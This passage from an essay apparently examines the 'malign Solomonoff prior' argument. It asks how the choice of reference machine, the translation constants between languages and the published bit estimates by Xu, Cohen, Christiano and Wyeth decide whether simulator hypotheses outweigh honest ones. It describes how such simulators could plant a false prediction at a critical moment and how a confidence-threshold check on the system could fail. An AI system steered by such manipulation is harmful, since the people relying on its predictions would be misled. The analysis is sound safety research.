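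A finite error bound can also be too large to be useful. Young notes that a poor choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large for any particular sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same weakness in predictors trained to imitate a universal prior. A guarantee about their average performance keeps its form under a change of machine, but its constants can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to translate between the machines. If translation takes c bits, the weight of a single hypothesis can grow by a factor of up to 4^c. For U and V, where c is about 480, that is about 2^960.

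Users of a passive inductor can also end up in AIXI's position. Suppose they ask what will happen if they switch on a new reactor. The simulators predict an explosion, so the users leave it off. The camera never records what the reactor would have done, and S keeps its weight for the same reason ν does. Christiano's reply to Wentworth relies on unchecked decisions, and this is one way they can arise.

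### Green, grue and gruesome machines

Philosophers know a version of this problem that involves words instead of machines. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the next one. Goodman argued that which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, green if not) would need a longer phrase to define "green".

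Neth applies this to universal machines by comparing two sequences, one of endless zeros and one of zeros followed by ones. Neth calls a machine "gruesome" if its program for the sequence that switches to ones is shorter than its program for endless zeros, and "natural" if it is longer. The recipe for V produces a gruesome machine if the built-in program prints ten zeros and then ones forever. After ten zeros, an inductor that uses this machine will assign a high probability to a one. Neth objects that Solomonoff's method by itself gives no reason to prefer the natural machine, and so no reason to expect another zero.

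Like grue, the simulator hypothesis S agrees with its rival D up to a certain moment and then departs from it. In Python, the program for ten zeros and then ones is the all-zeros program with a counter added, so it's longer. But S is a separate program rather than D with a counter added, and its length depends on how simple the simulators' universe is. A ban on gruesome machines would therefore put green ahead of grue, but it could easily leave S ahead of D.

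### Can a universal machine leave the simulators out?

V′ gives the simulators almost no weight, but no universal machine can give them zero weight. Some machine T ignores its input and prints whatever s prints. Every universal machine must have an index for T, and that index is a program that prints all of the simulators' output, including the false bit.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a tenfold dialect of Python, which Xu calls python^10, that shows how an attempt to build a machine that makes the prior safe can fail. Suppose a designer adds a rule that makes simulated universes very hard to write in the dialect's own code. The rule would accomplish little, because the shortest programs use "exec" to run as ordinary Python, where the rule doesn't apply.

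Removing "exec" from the language wouldn't solve the problem, because a program could still switch to another language by using more code. Xu points out that the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would then be to write an interpreter for some other language and write the rest in that language.

A longer wrapper doesn't necessarily put the simulators at a disadvantage. The "exec" wrapper adds 352 bits to each program. If S takes 480 bits in ordinary Python and D takes 500, the wrapped versions take 832 and 852, so the gap is still 20 bits. Whenever the shortest programs for both hypotheses go through the same interpreter, the gap is the same on the new machine as on the old one. To change the gap, a machine has to treat the two hypotheses differently, as V′ does by including d.

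### What the rigged machines prove

It is trivial that some universal machine makes the prior malign and that another makes it safe. The malign case requires only that some simulator program matches the data, however long that program is on any ordinary machine. In the 2026 chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg makes a similar complaint about the idea that practical prediction methods approximate Solomonoff's. For any computable method, we can define a universal machine that makes it count as an approximation, so calling a method an approximation doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

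V and V′ are both universal, but only one of them makes the prior malign. Any proof that the universal prior is malign, or that it isn't, must therefore use some property of the reference machine besides universality.

Xu describes the malign-prior argument as closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim, since a single simple universe of interested agents is enough. That seems right once the machine is fixed, but the argument also has to hold for every machine in some restricted class, such as the languages in which a real inductor might plausibly write its programs. Leike and Hutter treat their own constructions in a similar spirit, setting them aside as unnatural and hoping they will help in the search for a natural machine, although what should count as natural is a hard question.

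Whoever builds V′ must already have d, which specifies the exact laws of physics, the starting conditions, the location of the camera and the rule that turns its sensor's state into bits. Anyone who has d can predict the camera by running it and doesn't need an inductor. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that background knowledge can always be hard-coded into another universal computer. In that sense, V′ is U with 500 bits of knowledge about the world added. They prefer to keep the machine minimal and count such knowledge separately, in which case the direct hypothesis again takes 500 bits.

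A nearly correct version of d also fails. If it gets one bit of the record wrong, the inductor discards it and predicts as it would on U, where the simulators are 20 bits ahead.

A designer could more realistically build in only the part that we know. Suppose the laws of physics account for 200 of the 500 bits in D, and the designer adds them to U. D then takes about 300 bits. If the simulators' universe has different laws, S still takes about 480, and the gap falls from 20 to about −180. But if both universes obey the same laws, as in Dai's example, S also becomes about 200 bits shorter and the gap stays at about 20.

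If the designer instead looked for d by searching for the shortest program that matches the camera's record so far, the search would return s, because S also matches that record and is shorter on U. A designer who built s into the machine would have made V.

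## Is there a natural machine, and how far apart are the candidates?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually dismiss rigged machines as unnatural. Rathmanner and Hutter compare them to a computer with one long, arbitrary number built into its hardware, and assume the reference machine has no such bias. They concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition, but suggest a test for it.

### Short interpreters

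The test starts with a reference machine U that everyone accepts. Another machine W counts as natural if it has a short interpreter on U, which means that the translation constant c(W,U) is small. Hutter's *short compiler assumption* is that any two natural machines have short interpreters on each other. (A compiler translates a program before it runs and an interpreter translates as it goes, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

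A bias hidden in a language should show up as extra length in its interpreter. Suppose a programmer invents a language in which "print j" outputs some long, patternless string. The string looks simple in that language, but the interpreter can't be short because it has to contain the whole string. Rathmanner and Hutter make this point about assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, which they consider a fairly unbiased standard.

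They admit that nobody has defined what counts as short and that there is no machine everyone accepts. Choosing the most natural machine for the job would be circular. They answer that the exact choice hardly matters because the natural candidates are all close together. They also note that two universal machines that encode Turing machines the same way give the same output for every input, so we could look for a natural encoding instead, which may be easier to argue for.

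Leike's thesis discusses a two-way test, which requires each machine to have a short interpreter for the other. The test would exclude a machine that is easy to describe on U but so awkward to program that its interpreter for U takes thousands of bits.

### How long are real interpreters?

In 1965 Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one machine without being arbitrary, but he guessed that the complexity estimates from reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be nearly the same on any of these machines, since even a compressed copy of the novel takes millions of bits.

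John Tromp designed the language binary lambda calculus in 2004 to make such constants small and definite. His paper *Binary Lambda Calculus* explains that everything in the language is a function and that programs need only three codes. The code 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 refers to the input of one of the surrounding functions. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* reports that Tromp was responding to Gregory Chaitin, who had called lambda calculus more elegant than the programming language LISP but too slow to use.

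Tromp's self-interpreter, a program that runs any other program in the same language, is 232 bits long, which shows how little code an interpreter can require. This length isn't a distance between two machines, because a language needs no interpreter to run its own programs.

Tromp also gives an upper bound on the translation constant between two real languages. Brainfuck is a minimal language with eight one-character commands, most of which move along a tape or change what is on it. Tromp's interpreter for it takes 829 bits in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes, so the constant in that direction is at most about 829 bits, and less if a shorter interpreter exists. Tromp leaves the reverse, an interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in Brainfuck, as an exercise. It would probably be much longer, because 829 bits is only enough for about 104 characters of Brainfuck.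 Without it, we can't calculate how far the bit gap could move between the two languages.

Chaitin's LISP shows how much a single designer's small decisions can change the length of a program. One of his programs reads bits in pairs and prints one bit for each matching pair, stopping when the two bits differ, so that 0011001101 becomes 0101. In the alternative version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, this program has 24 characters and takes 168 bits. In the fourth version, it needs four fewer brackets and takes 140 bits. The book version prints the same 24-character text but counts it as 469 bits, probably because it writes out every abbreviation in full first. The length of this one small program therefore varies by 329 bits across languages that nobody would call rigged.

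We could also look for a natural machine by choosing the smallest. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal Turing machine with 4 states and 6 symbols, whose table needs 22 entries. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one with 15 states and 2 symbols. Which is smaller depends on whether we count states or symbols. If we instead count the bits needed to write out each table, with every entry giving a symbol, a direction and a next state, Rogozhin's machine takes about 120 bits and Neary and Woods's about 180. But this count still depends on how we write the table, and it favours Turing machines over other kinds of computer.

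A more serious problem is that these tiny machines simulate other machines indirectly, and the user must first rewrite the whole input in a longer code. A universal machine in Wood and colleagues' sense must accept a fixed index followed by another machine's unchanged program. The tiny machines would need extra rules to do this, and their famous sizes don't include those rules.

| Figure | Bits | What it measures |
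|---|---|---|
| Rogozhin's 4-state, 6-symbol machine | about 120 | Its table of rules, without the input code |
| Neary and Woods's 15-state, 2-symbol machine | about 180 | Its table of rules, without the input code |
| Tromp's self-interpreter | 232 | Binary lambda calculus described in its own code |
| Tromp's machine for the byte version | 355 | The byte version described in the original code |
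| Xu's "exec" wrapper | 352 | Upper limit on the constant from Python to the tenfold dialect |
| Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter | 829 | Upper limit on the constant from Brainfuck to the byte version |
| Joining two programs in Chaitin's LISP | 56 or 140 | Overhead for printing two outputs as a pair |
| Decoding doubled bits in Chaitin's LISP | 140, 168 or 469 | Length of one program in three versions |
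| Copying a string of stated length in Chaitin's LISP | 441, 525 or 1,148 | Overhead in the same three versions |

Kolmogorov's guess holds up well, since most of these figures are in the hundreds. But only the "exec" wrapper and the Brainfuck interpreter translate between two languages, and each works in only one direction. The other figures give only a rough idea of how much code translation takes.

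A translation constant is also a worst case, so the lengths of any two particular hypotheses may change much less than the constant allows. Tromp's program for the prime numbers takes 167 bits, and Tromp compares it with a 23-character Haskell expression, which takes 184. The difference is only 17 bits, although a full Haskell interpreter would be enormous. However, the Haskell expression is short partly because it calls library functions that Tromp's program has to do without.

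### Can the test detect a rigged machine?

Interpreting U on V, the machine with the simulator program s built in, takes only one bit, so that direction of the test is uninformative. In the other direction, an interpreter on U takes about L_U(S) bits plus some connecting code for V, and about L_U(D) bits plus the connecting code for V′, which has the direct program d built in.

Christiano guesses that the simulators' universe and its output channel take only a handful of bits. Suppose S takes 60 bits on U, D takes 500, and the connecting code takes 50. Then the interpreter for V is about 110 bits long, less than half the length of Tromp's self-interpreter, and the one for V′ is about 550 bits long. If the test allows interpreters of up to 300 bits, it accepts V, which has the simulators built in, and rejects V′, which has the true physics built in.

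This is less damaging to the test than it sounds, because V hardly changes the result in this example. The gap on U is already 440 bits in the simulators' favour, and V only raises it to 500. V can reverse the result on U only if S is longer than D on U. Suppose S takes 600 bits on U and D takes 500. U then favours the direct hypothesis by 100 bits and V favours the simulators by 500, but an interpreter for V needs at least 599 bits. So if the test's limit is below 499 bits, V can pass only when the prior on U already favours the simulators.

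A limit that low would exclude Brainfuck, unless someone greatly shortens Tromp's interpreter. A limit of 900 bits would admit Brainfuck, but it would also admit V′, and V in the case where V reverses the verdict.

A designer can also rig a machine with a shorter interpreter by building in only part of a program. In the running example, S takes 480 bits on U and D takes 500. Suppose a new machine runs U on the first 40 bits of d followed by the rest of the input when its input begins with 0, and on the rest of the input alone when it begins with 1. The direct hypothesis now takes 461 bits and the simulator hypothesis 481, so the simulators' 20-bit lead has become a 20-bit deficit. An interpreter for this machine on U needs only about 40 bits plus the connecting code. Building in the first 40 bits of s instead would widen the simulators' lead from 20 bits to 60, with an interpreter of the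 same length. Each bit of bias adds about one bit to the interpreter, so a test loose enough to admit real languages can't detect a bias of this size in either direction.

Comparing the candidates only with one another, instead of with an agreed machine U, doesn't rule out languages with the simulators built in. Given a family of languages with short interpreters for one another, we can add to each language a command that runs s from anywhere in a program. An interpreter between two of the new languages is only slightly longer than before, since it can translate one language's command into the other's. The new family therefore meets Hutter's assumption about as well as the old one, even though every language in it has the simulators built in.

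Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine may also pass this test, because the interpreters can be short in both directions when the policy it enforces is as simple as doing nothing.

### Müller's random walk

U and V do differ in one way that a test might use: it takes 1 bit to interpret U on V but about 480 to interpret V on U. Markus Müller, a mathematician, tried to turn this kind of asymmetry into a definition. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proposes giving every universal machine a weight, μ(U), so that machines that are hard to interpret on others get very little. The machine-independent probability of a string x would then be the weighted average

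P(x) = Σ μ(U) P_U(x)

where P_U(x) is the chance that U prints x when its input is coin flips.

To find the weights, Müller considers a random walk from machine to machine:

1. Start at any universal machine and give it one coin flip as input.
2. Once it has read the bit, treat it as a new machine whose input is whatever comes next.
3. Move to that machine if it is still universal. If it isn't, move to the machine that the other bit would have produced, which must be universal.
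4. Flip the coin again.

The hope is that, in the long run, the walk spends a fixed share of its time at each machine, regardless of where it starts. These shares, called a stationary distribution, would be the weights.

The walk seems to spend little time at V, as it should. If V reads a 0, it can only run s, so it is no longer universal. The walk must therefore move from V to U at the next step. Returning from U to V takes a sequence of at least 479 particular bits, which hardly ever occurs.

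Müller proves a limit on the weights that makes this less reassuring. If U and V both belong to a set of machines with a stationary distribution, then

2^−c(V,U) ≤ μ(V)/μ(U) ≤ 2^c(U,V)

With constants of about 480 and 1, V's weight can be anywhere from 2^−480 to 2 times U's weight. V could still be common if the walk often reached it from some other machine.

Even if V had the lowest weight allowed, averaging might not change the comparison under U much. V gives S half its prior, so it would contribute about half of 2^−480 times U's weight to the average. This nearly equals U's own contribution, which is 2^−480 times its weight because its program for S is 480 bits long. The same calculation for V′ and D gives contributions near 2^−500, so the simulators would still lead by about 20 bits.

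In any case, Müller proves that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses a machine, M₁, that reads its input in blocks of one bit, then two bits, then three, and so on. If a block is all zeros, M₁ behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. This has a chance of 1/2 at the first block, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. After each block that isn't all zeros, the walk moves to a slightly altered copy: M₂, then M₃, and so on. The chance that it never meets a block of zeros is

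(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ has at least a 28.9% chance of following this chain forever. The walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, and every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps producing modified copies of itself.

Restricting the set of machines can give the walk a stationary distribution. One exists in Müller's example, where every machine has the same reset word, a string that makes it behave like one chosen home machine. If the reset word has 10 bits, the home machine has a weight of at least 1/1,024. But the result depends on which reset word and home machine someone chooses.

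Müller shows that no restricted set of machines can be uniquely natural either. If one set works, we can get another that works equally well by applying the same computable one-to-one swap of strings to every machine's output. The strings' probabilities are then swapped in the same way. Müller interprets this as renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, the same state of a gas would have different complexities depending on whether we recorded all the positions first or all the velocities first.

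Renaming can reverse the prediction that matters in the malign-prior argument. Suppose the simulators send their first false bit at position one billion. Let U* be a machine that runs its input on U and flips the billionth bit of the output. The 480-bit program that prints the simulators' false bit on U prints the camera's true bit on U*, and the 500-bit program for D now prints the false one. If these are the only programs left, the million-to-one odds now favour the true bit.

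An interpreter for U* on U only has to run the program that follows it and flip the billionth bit of the output. The same string also interprets U on U*, because U* flips that bit back. The two translation constants are therefore equal, and neither the two-way test nor any asymmetry between U and U* can show which is natural. Either machine can be described as the other with an odd exception added, depending on which one you start with, as with green and grue.

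We could try to be neutral between the two machines by putting both in the set. Müller proves that if a set with a stationary distribution is closed under a renaming and its inverse, the set gives any string and its renamed version the same probability. But a set that is neutral about flipping the billionth bit must give both values of that bit the same probability, whatever the previous bits were. If it is neutral about flipping each bit separately, all strings of the same length are equally likely and an inductor learns nothing from its data, so a prior that can learn has to favour some namings over others.

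Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The proofs are about the random walk, and the wider conclusion rests on an argument from renaming, not a theorem about all possible criteria. A criterion could reject U* on the grounds that flipping the billionth bit is an unnecessary complication. But it would then need a measure of the complexity of renamings, which would depend on a reference machine.

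### Does the choice stay subjective?

Müller later fixed an arbitrary universal machine, as most people in the field do, in *Law without law* (2017), an attempt to derive physics from the states of observers. The paper notes that any other machine would give the same probabilities up to a constant factor.

Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a good argument for a single most natural machine, but thinks it would have to come from outside Solomonoff's theory. The theory recommends universal priors because they eventually predict every computable sequence, which is true of all of them. Sterkenburg adds that arguments for a particular machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An inductive bias is an assumption about what the data will probably be like, and Sterkenburg advises people to choose theirs openly.

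Choosing the universal machine that is easiest to build in our universe, in order to avoid arbitrary human conventions, may be sensible, but it already assumes that hypotheses resembling our physics deserve more prior weight than the simulators' universe. Such a machine might well shorten the description of the laws of physics in the direct hypothesis without shortening the description of a universe with different laws.

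The dilemma in Neth's title arises because computable approximations to the priors may not converge. Defenders of Solomonoff's method must either keep ideal priors that nobody can use or accept that the choice of machine stays subjective. The first option is no better for the malign-prior argument, because the ideal priors may converge too late.

Neth also mentions that predictions depend on how we encode the world, such as the state of the stock market, as bits, but sets this aside because the dependence on the machine is more direct. Müller's renaming argument suggests that the two problems are closely related. Even if everyone agreed on U, changing how the camera's sensor readings are encoded as bits could change the lengths of both D and S.

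Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine and finally decided that one would be useless. He later held that the reference machine should encode what a predictor already knows, so people with different experience should use different machines. By that standard, adding well-established physics to U is good practice rather than rigging.

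## Do the constants matter for the bit comparison?

Translation constants between ordinary programming languages seem to be hundreds of bits, enough to reverse a lead of 20 bits but not one of 10,000. Christiano and the people who argued with him have guessed at the lengths of parts of the two hypotheses, and most of their guesses are smaller than the constants. None of them has estimated the difference in total length between the two.

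### How many bits does a universe of agents take?

Christiano guesses that Turing machines with two to four states can hold habitable universes. We can convert this guess to bits by counting the bits needed to write out such a machine's table. If the tape has two symbols, each entry needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction, and one or two for the next state. A two-state machine has four entries and takes 12 bits, and a four-state machine has eight and takes 32. Rogozhin's universal machine also has four states, but it uses six symbols, so its table takes about 120 bits. Christiano doesn't give a number of symbols, so his guess could mean a dozen bits or more than a hundred.

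He also guesses that, among programs that do anything interesting, the simulators together could plausibly hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 or 30 bits. He adds that the figure depends on the encoding.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits: 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life in the most compact language on Xu's list, 8 for a starting pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight square, and about 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points out that 10 live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and that 12 are enough for one that copies itself in a variant called HighLife. But growing and copying are a long way from intelligence, and Xu doesn't offer a pattern that produces intelligence. Xu's final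 range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, is wide enough to allow for this weakness.

Xu's other programs for the Game of Life take 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Xu uses the smallest figure because simulators can concentrate on inductors whose machines suit them. In the 96-byte language, the same universe, pattern and reading rule would take about 106 bytes, or 848 bits, which is 720 bits more than with the smallest figure.

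That difference also puts a lower bound on the translation constant. If 6 and 96 bytes are the shortest possible programs in the two languages, an interpreter for the compact language written in the wordier one must take at least 720 bits. If it took only 500, the wordier language could run the 6-byte program in 548 bits, and its 768-bit program would not be the shortest.

### Is a megabyte of data the right comparison?

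Xu argues that the 10 to 1,000 bytes for the simulators' universe are few compared with the length of the whole program. By the time someone rests an important decision on a universal prior, their data will include evidence that they use such a prior, that the decision is important, and which machine they use. Xu guesses that this comes to at least a megabyte. Any program that still fits the data must then be at least a million bytes long, and the simulators' universe would take up no more than a thousandth of it.

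One reader objected that the simulators have to compete with the true explanation of the data, not with the raw data. In an orderly universe, the true explanation is much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte referred to the length of the data's shortest description.

On that reading, the objection to the number fails, but the number no longer favors the simulators. If no program shorter than a million bytes prints the data, then S, which also prints the data, must be at least a million bytes long. Xu's 1,000 bytes specify only the simulators' universe. The other 999,000 are needed to pick out this inductor's record from everything else the simulators might imitate. The megabyte is a minimum length for both hypotheses, so it can't show which is shorter.

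The same reader named two ways S could still take fewer bits than D. The simulators might need fewer bits to find the data because they look only for important decisions, or they might value our universe for its own sake and give it more of their attention. In both cases, they have to save more bits than it takes to specify their universe. If D takes 8 million bits and the simulators' universe takes 8,000, they need to save more than a tenth of one per cent. Nobody has shown that they would save anything close to that.

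### Cohen's estimates

The most detailed estimates come from Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long critique of Christiano's argument and then debated it with him in the comments. Cohen compares the simulators with a different rival from the direct hypothesis: a program that searches possible universes for data on which somebody bases an important decision, then prints those data with the weights the universal prior gives them. The program's code makes the anthropic update directly, without simulators who could later decide to lie.

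Cohen gave each item a best guess and a range, both in bits. The range covers the middle half of where he thought his guess might end up if he spent an hour on it. The totals are simple sums.

| Item | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents evolve | 10–50 | 18 |
| 2. The output has not yet begun when they appear | 10–30 | 18 |
| 3. They guess correctly how to control the output | 18–150 | 40 |
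| 4. They decide to imitate important data | 8–35 | 15 |
| 5. They decide to falsify a prediction | 1–12 | 5 |
| Simulators' total | 47–277 | 96 |
| The search program | 18–100 | 30 |

On these guesses the search program leads by 66 bits, or odds of about 7 × 10^19 to one. The ranges are much less decisive. If they are fairly correlated, as Cohen says, adding up their ends is a reasonable approximation, and the two totals overlap between 47 and 100 bits.

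Both programs also need bits to single out our camera from the other important data, but the number is the same for each, and Cohen leaves it out. Christiano puts it at the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions that the simulators want to influence. The simulators can't reduce it by imitating fewer targets. If they imitate only 1% of the important data, each target gets about 7 bits more weight, but only about 1% of such simulators will have chosen our camera, which cancels the gain.

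If the search program were 66 bits shorter than S, the prior would be safe even if S were shorter than D. In the running example, where S takes 480 bits and D takes 500, the search program would take 414. Its honest predictions would outweigh those of S, and the 20-bit difference between S and D would hardly matter. But the table doesn't show whether S or D is shorter, because it doesn't include D.

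Christiano replied that the simulators should get a similar shortcut. A program could search possible universes for a pattern that a civilisation had made on purpose to get its message read, and this search would replace the first three items. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits. He also lowered item 3 to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60, which cuts the simulators' total to 81 bits and the search program's lead to 51.

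Cohen's very preliminary view was that the two kinds of search are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If we take 15 as the limit and keep the 20 bits for items 4 and 5, the honest search leads by 5 to 35 bits. Christiano thinks that a search for deliberate messages would mostly make item 4 unnecessary, since it finds only civilisations that have decided to send one. That leaves 5 bits for item 5, and the result is anywhere from a 10-bit lead for the simulators to a 20-bit lead for the honest search. The disagreement has shrunk from 66 bits to about the length of two characters of code, and it is unclear which side leads even before anyone changes the machine.

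The number of bits needed to specify the honest search depends heavily on the machine, because the program has to contain the universal prior and so needs a way to run arbitrary programs. Christiano argued that even simple interpreters are far more complicated than the simplest universes written in the same language. Cohen thought the simulators would face the same overhead, because worlds that organise themselves into life should be no more common than worlds that organise themselves into this kind of computation.

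Tromp's self-interpreter takes 232 bits, more than twice the upper end of Cohen's range for the whole search program. Python's "exec()" does the same job in 48 bits. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Cohen's, because he counts from the length of the most basic working programs. But the two languages differ by 184 bits on this component alone, nearly three times the lead in his table.

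### Christiano's "blow-out"

Before Cohen produced his table, Christiano called the quantitative question a "blow-out" in the simulators' favour. He was making a different comparison, between two kinds of rule for reading data out of a universe: those that read from a camera on Earth and those that read from something an advanced civilisation can control.

Christiano asks us to imagine that our physics is the Game of Life. The camera's data are stored on a moving hard drive, as magnetised spots made of huge numbers of cells, so a program that reads them needs a lot of extra code. A civilisation that understood its physics could instead write a message into a single cell, one bit per time step, and repeat it in many places and formats. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading the camera that was simpler than every rule the civilisation could exploit. He concedes that the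 camera has two advantages, since it exists earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting things to read, but he considers both small.

The example makes it plausible that a deliberate signal is easier to read than a camera. It doesn't settle the bit gap, because S also needs bits to specify the simulators' universe and their choice of this camera over other targets. Christiano doesn't put a number on the advantage either. In a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a reader complains that the verbal arguments include no count of how many universes of agents and how many users of the prior fit into programs of a given length, and asks for at least an attempt at one.

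The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so specifying one of them without a shortcut takes about 266 bits. Savings on location could therefore run to hundreds of bits. A 100-bit advantage would mean overwhelming odds, about 10^30 to one. But 100 bits is only about twelve characters of code, and is smaller than the translation constants that people have managed to bound.

### Which terms depend on the machine?

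Some bit penalties come from counts or shares, and these are much the same on every machine. If one civilisation in a thousand takes up the project, S loses 10 bits whichever language the inductor uses. Items 4 and 5 in Cohen's table are of this kind. Unpredictable camera noise also adds about one bit to the length of both hypotheses for each bit of noise, since a program that didn't supply the noise would print the wrong record. An arbitrary starting pattern of 64 cells takes about 64 bits in any language that doesn't have it built in.

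Unlike shares, rules can be short in one language and long in another. This applies to the laws of a universe, the procedure for reading its output and the definition of an important decision. Item 3 involves both a share and rules, because the simulators' chance of guessing the output rule is a share, but the choice of machine determines how much weight each possible rule gets.

A rule that both hypotheses need doesn't affect the bit comparison. In Wei Dai's same-physics version of the argument, which Wyeth reprints in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the bits that specify the physical laws cancel, and only the starting conditions and the pointers can differ.

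Dai's trillion simulated copies of the inductor's world give the simulators about 40 bits, since a trillion is roughly 2^40. Suppose the two sets of starting conditions are equally long, which removes the most variable term from the comparison. Suppose also that a pointer to any one copy takes 25 bits more than a pointer to the real inductor, and that one civilisation in a thousand runs the simulations, which subtracts about 10 bits. The simulators then lead by about 5 bits. The 40 and the 10 are the same on every machine, but the 25 is not, and a machine that made it 31 would put D ahead.

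More data need not reduce the number of copies that match the record. Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each copy some time after interfering with it and use the computer to start a new one from the inductor's undisturbed history. The number of matching copies would then stay about the same.

Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the simulators interfere. There are only about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million moments can have descriptions that short. In a record of a billion bits, that is one moment in a thousand. The reference machine affects which moments have short descriptions, but the limit on their number is the same for all machines. Wyeth concludes that the inductor should eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation that the simulators interfere with. This could take many years, because description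 lengths grow very slowly as time passes.

### What is left when the physics differs

Wyeth's own analysis allows the simulators' universe to have different laws. S then has to specify those laws and also pick out our physics from all the universes that the simulators might imitate. D needs our physics too, so that cost appears on both sides. If A is the length of the simulators' universe, r is the number of bits needed to find the inductor among all the places in our universe, and q is the number needed to find it among decision-makers only, the gap is

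G_U = (r − q) − A

The running example fits this pattern if our physics takes 200 bits, r is 300, q is 152 and A is Xu's estimate of 128 bits. D then takes 200 + 300 = 500 bits, and S takes 128 + 200 + 152 = 480. The simulators save 148 bits by looking only for decision-makers, while specifying their universe adds 128.

The bits for our physics cancel only if the simulators rank possible universes roughly as the inductor's machine does, because the number of bits on the simulators' side depends on the share of attention they give our physics. If their ranking stays fixed while a designer adds our physics to U, only D gets shorter.

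When the bit counts do match, A remains, and it is the term with the best evidence of large differences between languages. If we replace Xu's 6-byte rules with the 96-byte version and change nothing else, A rises from 128 to 848 and the gap falls from 20 to −700. That overstates the likely effect, because a wordier language would probably increase r − q too, but r − q would have to grow by more than 700 bits for the simulators to lead again.

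In the other direction there may be a ceiling. Wyeth points out that intelligent life pervades the simulators' universe, so anyone who can describe that universe can describe intelligence in a few more bits. A direct hypothesis could borrow the description to find its inductor. If the extra step takes e bits, then r is at most A + e + q, and substituting this into the formula gives

G_U ≤ e

However simple their universe, the simulators can't lead by more than e bits, so Wyeth thinks they don't drastically beat the alternatives. The argument works on any machine, but e varies between machines and nobody has estimated it. Recognising in our universe the same thing that fills another universe may be harder than it sounds.

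If e is small, a change of machine can put the simulators hundreds of bits behind but never far ahead. So either Christiano's "blow-out" claim is wrong or e is large.

### A worked example

Suppose D takes 500 bits on U and S takes 480, a gap of 20 bits. Let c(U,V) be 800 bits, close to the length of Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter, and let c(V,U) be 400. The invariance theorem guarantees that the gap keeps its sign on V only if it exceeds the sum of the two constants. That sum is 1,200 bits, so the gap on V could be anywhere from −1,180 to 1,220 bits and could have either sign.

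In this example, the simulators can't have a large enough lead on U to guarantee that they also lead on V. Their lead is L_U(D) minus L_U(S), so it can't exceed L_U(D), which is 500 bits. A lead of more than 1,200 bits would require D to be longer than 1,200 bits. If D took Xu's 8 million bits and the simulators led by 5,000 bits on U, they would still lead on V, by between 3,800 and 6,200 bits.

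The worst case is a poor guide to what usually happens, though. Any program for U runs on V after an 800-bit interpreter, so D takes at most 1,300 bits there and S at most 1,280. Let a be the number of bits that D saves when a programmer finds something shorter for V, and let b be the same for S. Then

L_V(D) = L_U(D) + c(U,V) − a

L_V(S) = L_U(S) + c(U,V) − b

G_V = G_U + b − a

The constant has dropped out, and the shift is simply the difference between the two savings. Here are four possibilities, in bits.

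| Shortest programs on V | D | S | Bit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the interpreter | 1,300 | 1,280 | 20 |
| Only S uses it | 900 | 1,280 | −380 |
| Only D uses it | 1,300 | 900 | 400 |
| Neither uses it | 1,180 | 1,170 | 10 |

In the second row, V has operations that suit our physics, and D saves 400 bits. In the third, V's operations suit the simulators' universe, and S saves 380. Wyeth's ceiling would rule out the third row unless e were at least 400 on V. In the last row, D saves 120 bits and S saves 110, perhaps because both need loops, arithmetic and large arrays, which V handles similarly for each.

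The first and last rows seem the most natural for general-purpose languages, since both hypotheses are long simulations that need similar tools. But a 20-bit lead can disappear even if the savings are similar, because D needs to save only 21 bits more than S, which is less than three characters of code. Cohen's 66-bit lead would take just over eight characters to overturn. On the published estimates, then, the choice between ordinary languages could decide which hypothesis is ahead, although nobody has written either program to check.

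A change of machine has little effect on the inductor's predictions unless it brings the gap to within about 10 bits of zero, or past it. Christiano notes that if the simulators outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to one, they have 99.9% of the weight, and that halving their share of the prior still leaves them with 99.8%.

### The 30-bit threshold

Larger gaps still matter to someone who wants to detect the simulators. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested confidence thresholds as a defence, where a system acts only when the hypotheses that still have appreciable weight agree, and otherwise stops and asks a person. If D keeps enough weight to count, its disagreement with S at the critical moment will halt the system.

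Christiano replied, in a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, that this fails once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. D then has less than a billionth, a gap of about 30 bits. A designer could set the threshold lower, but Kosoy had pointed out in the same discussion that a system that pauses over every tiny conflict will always be paused.

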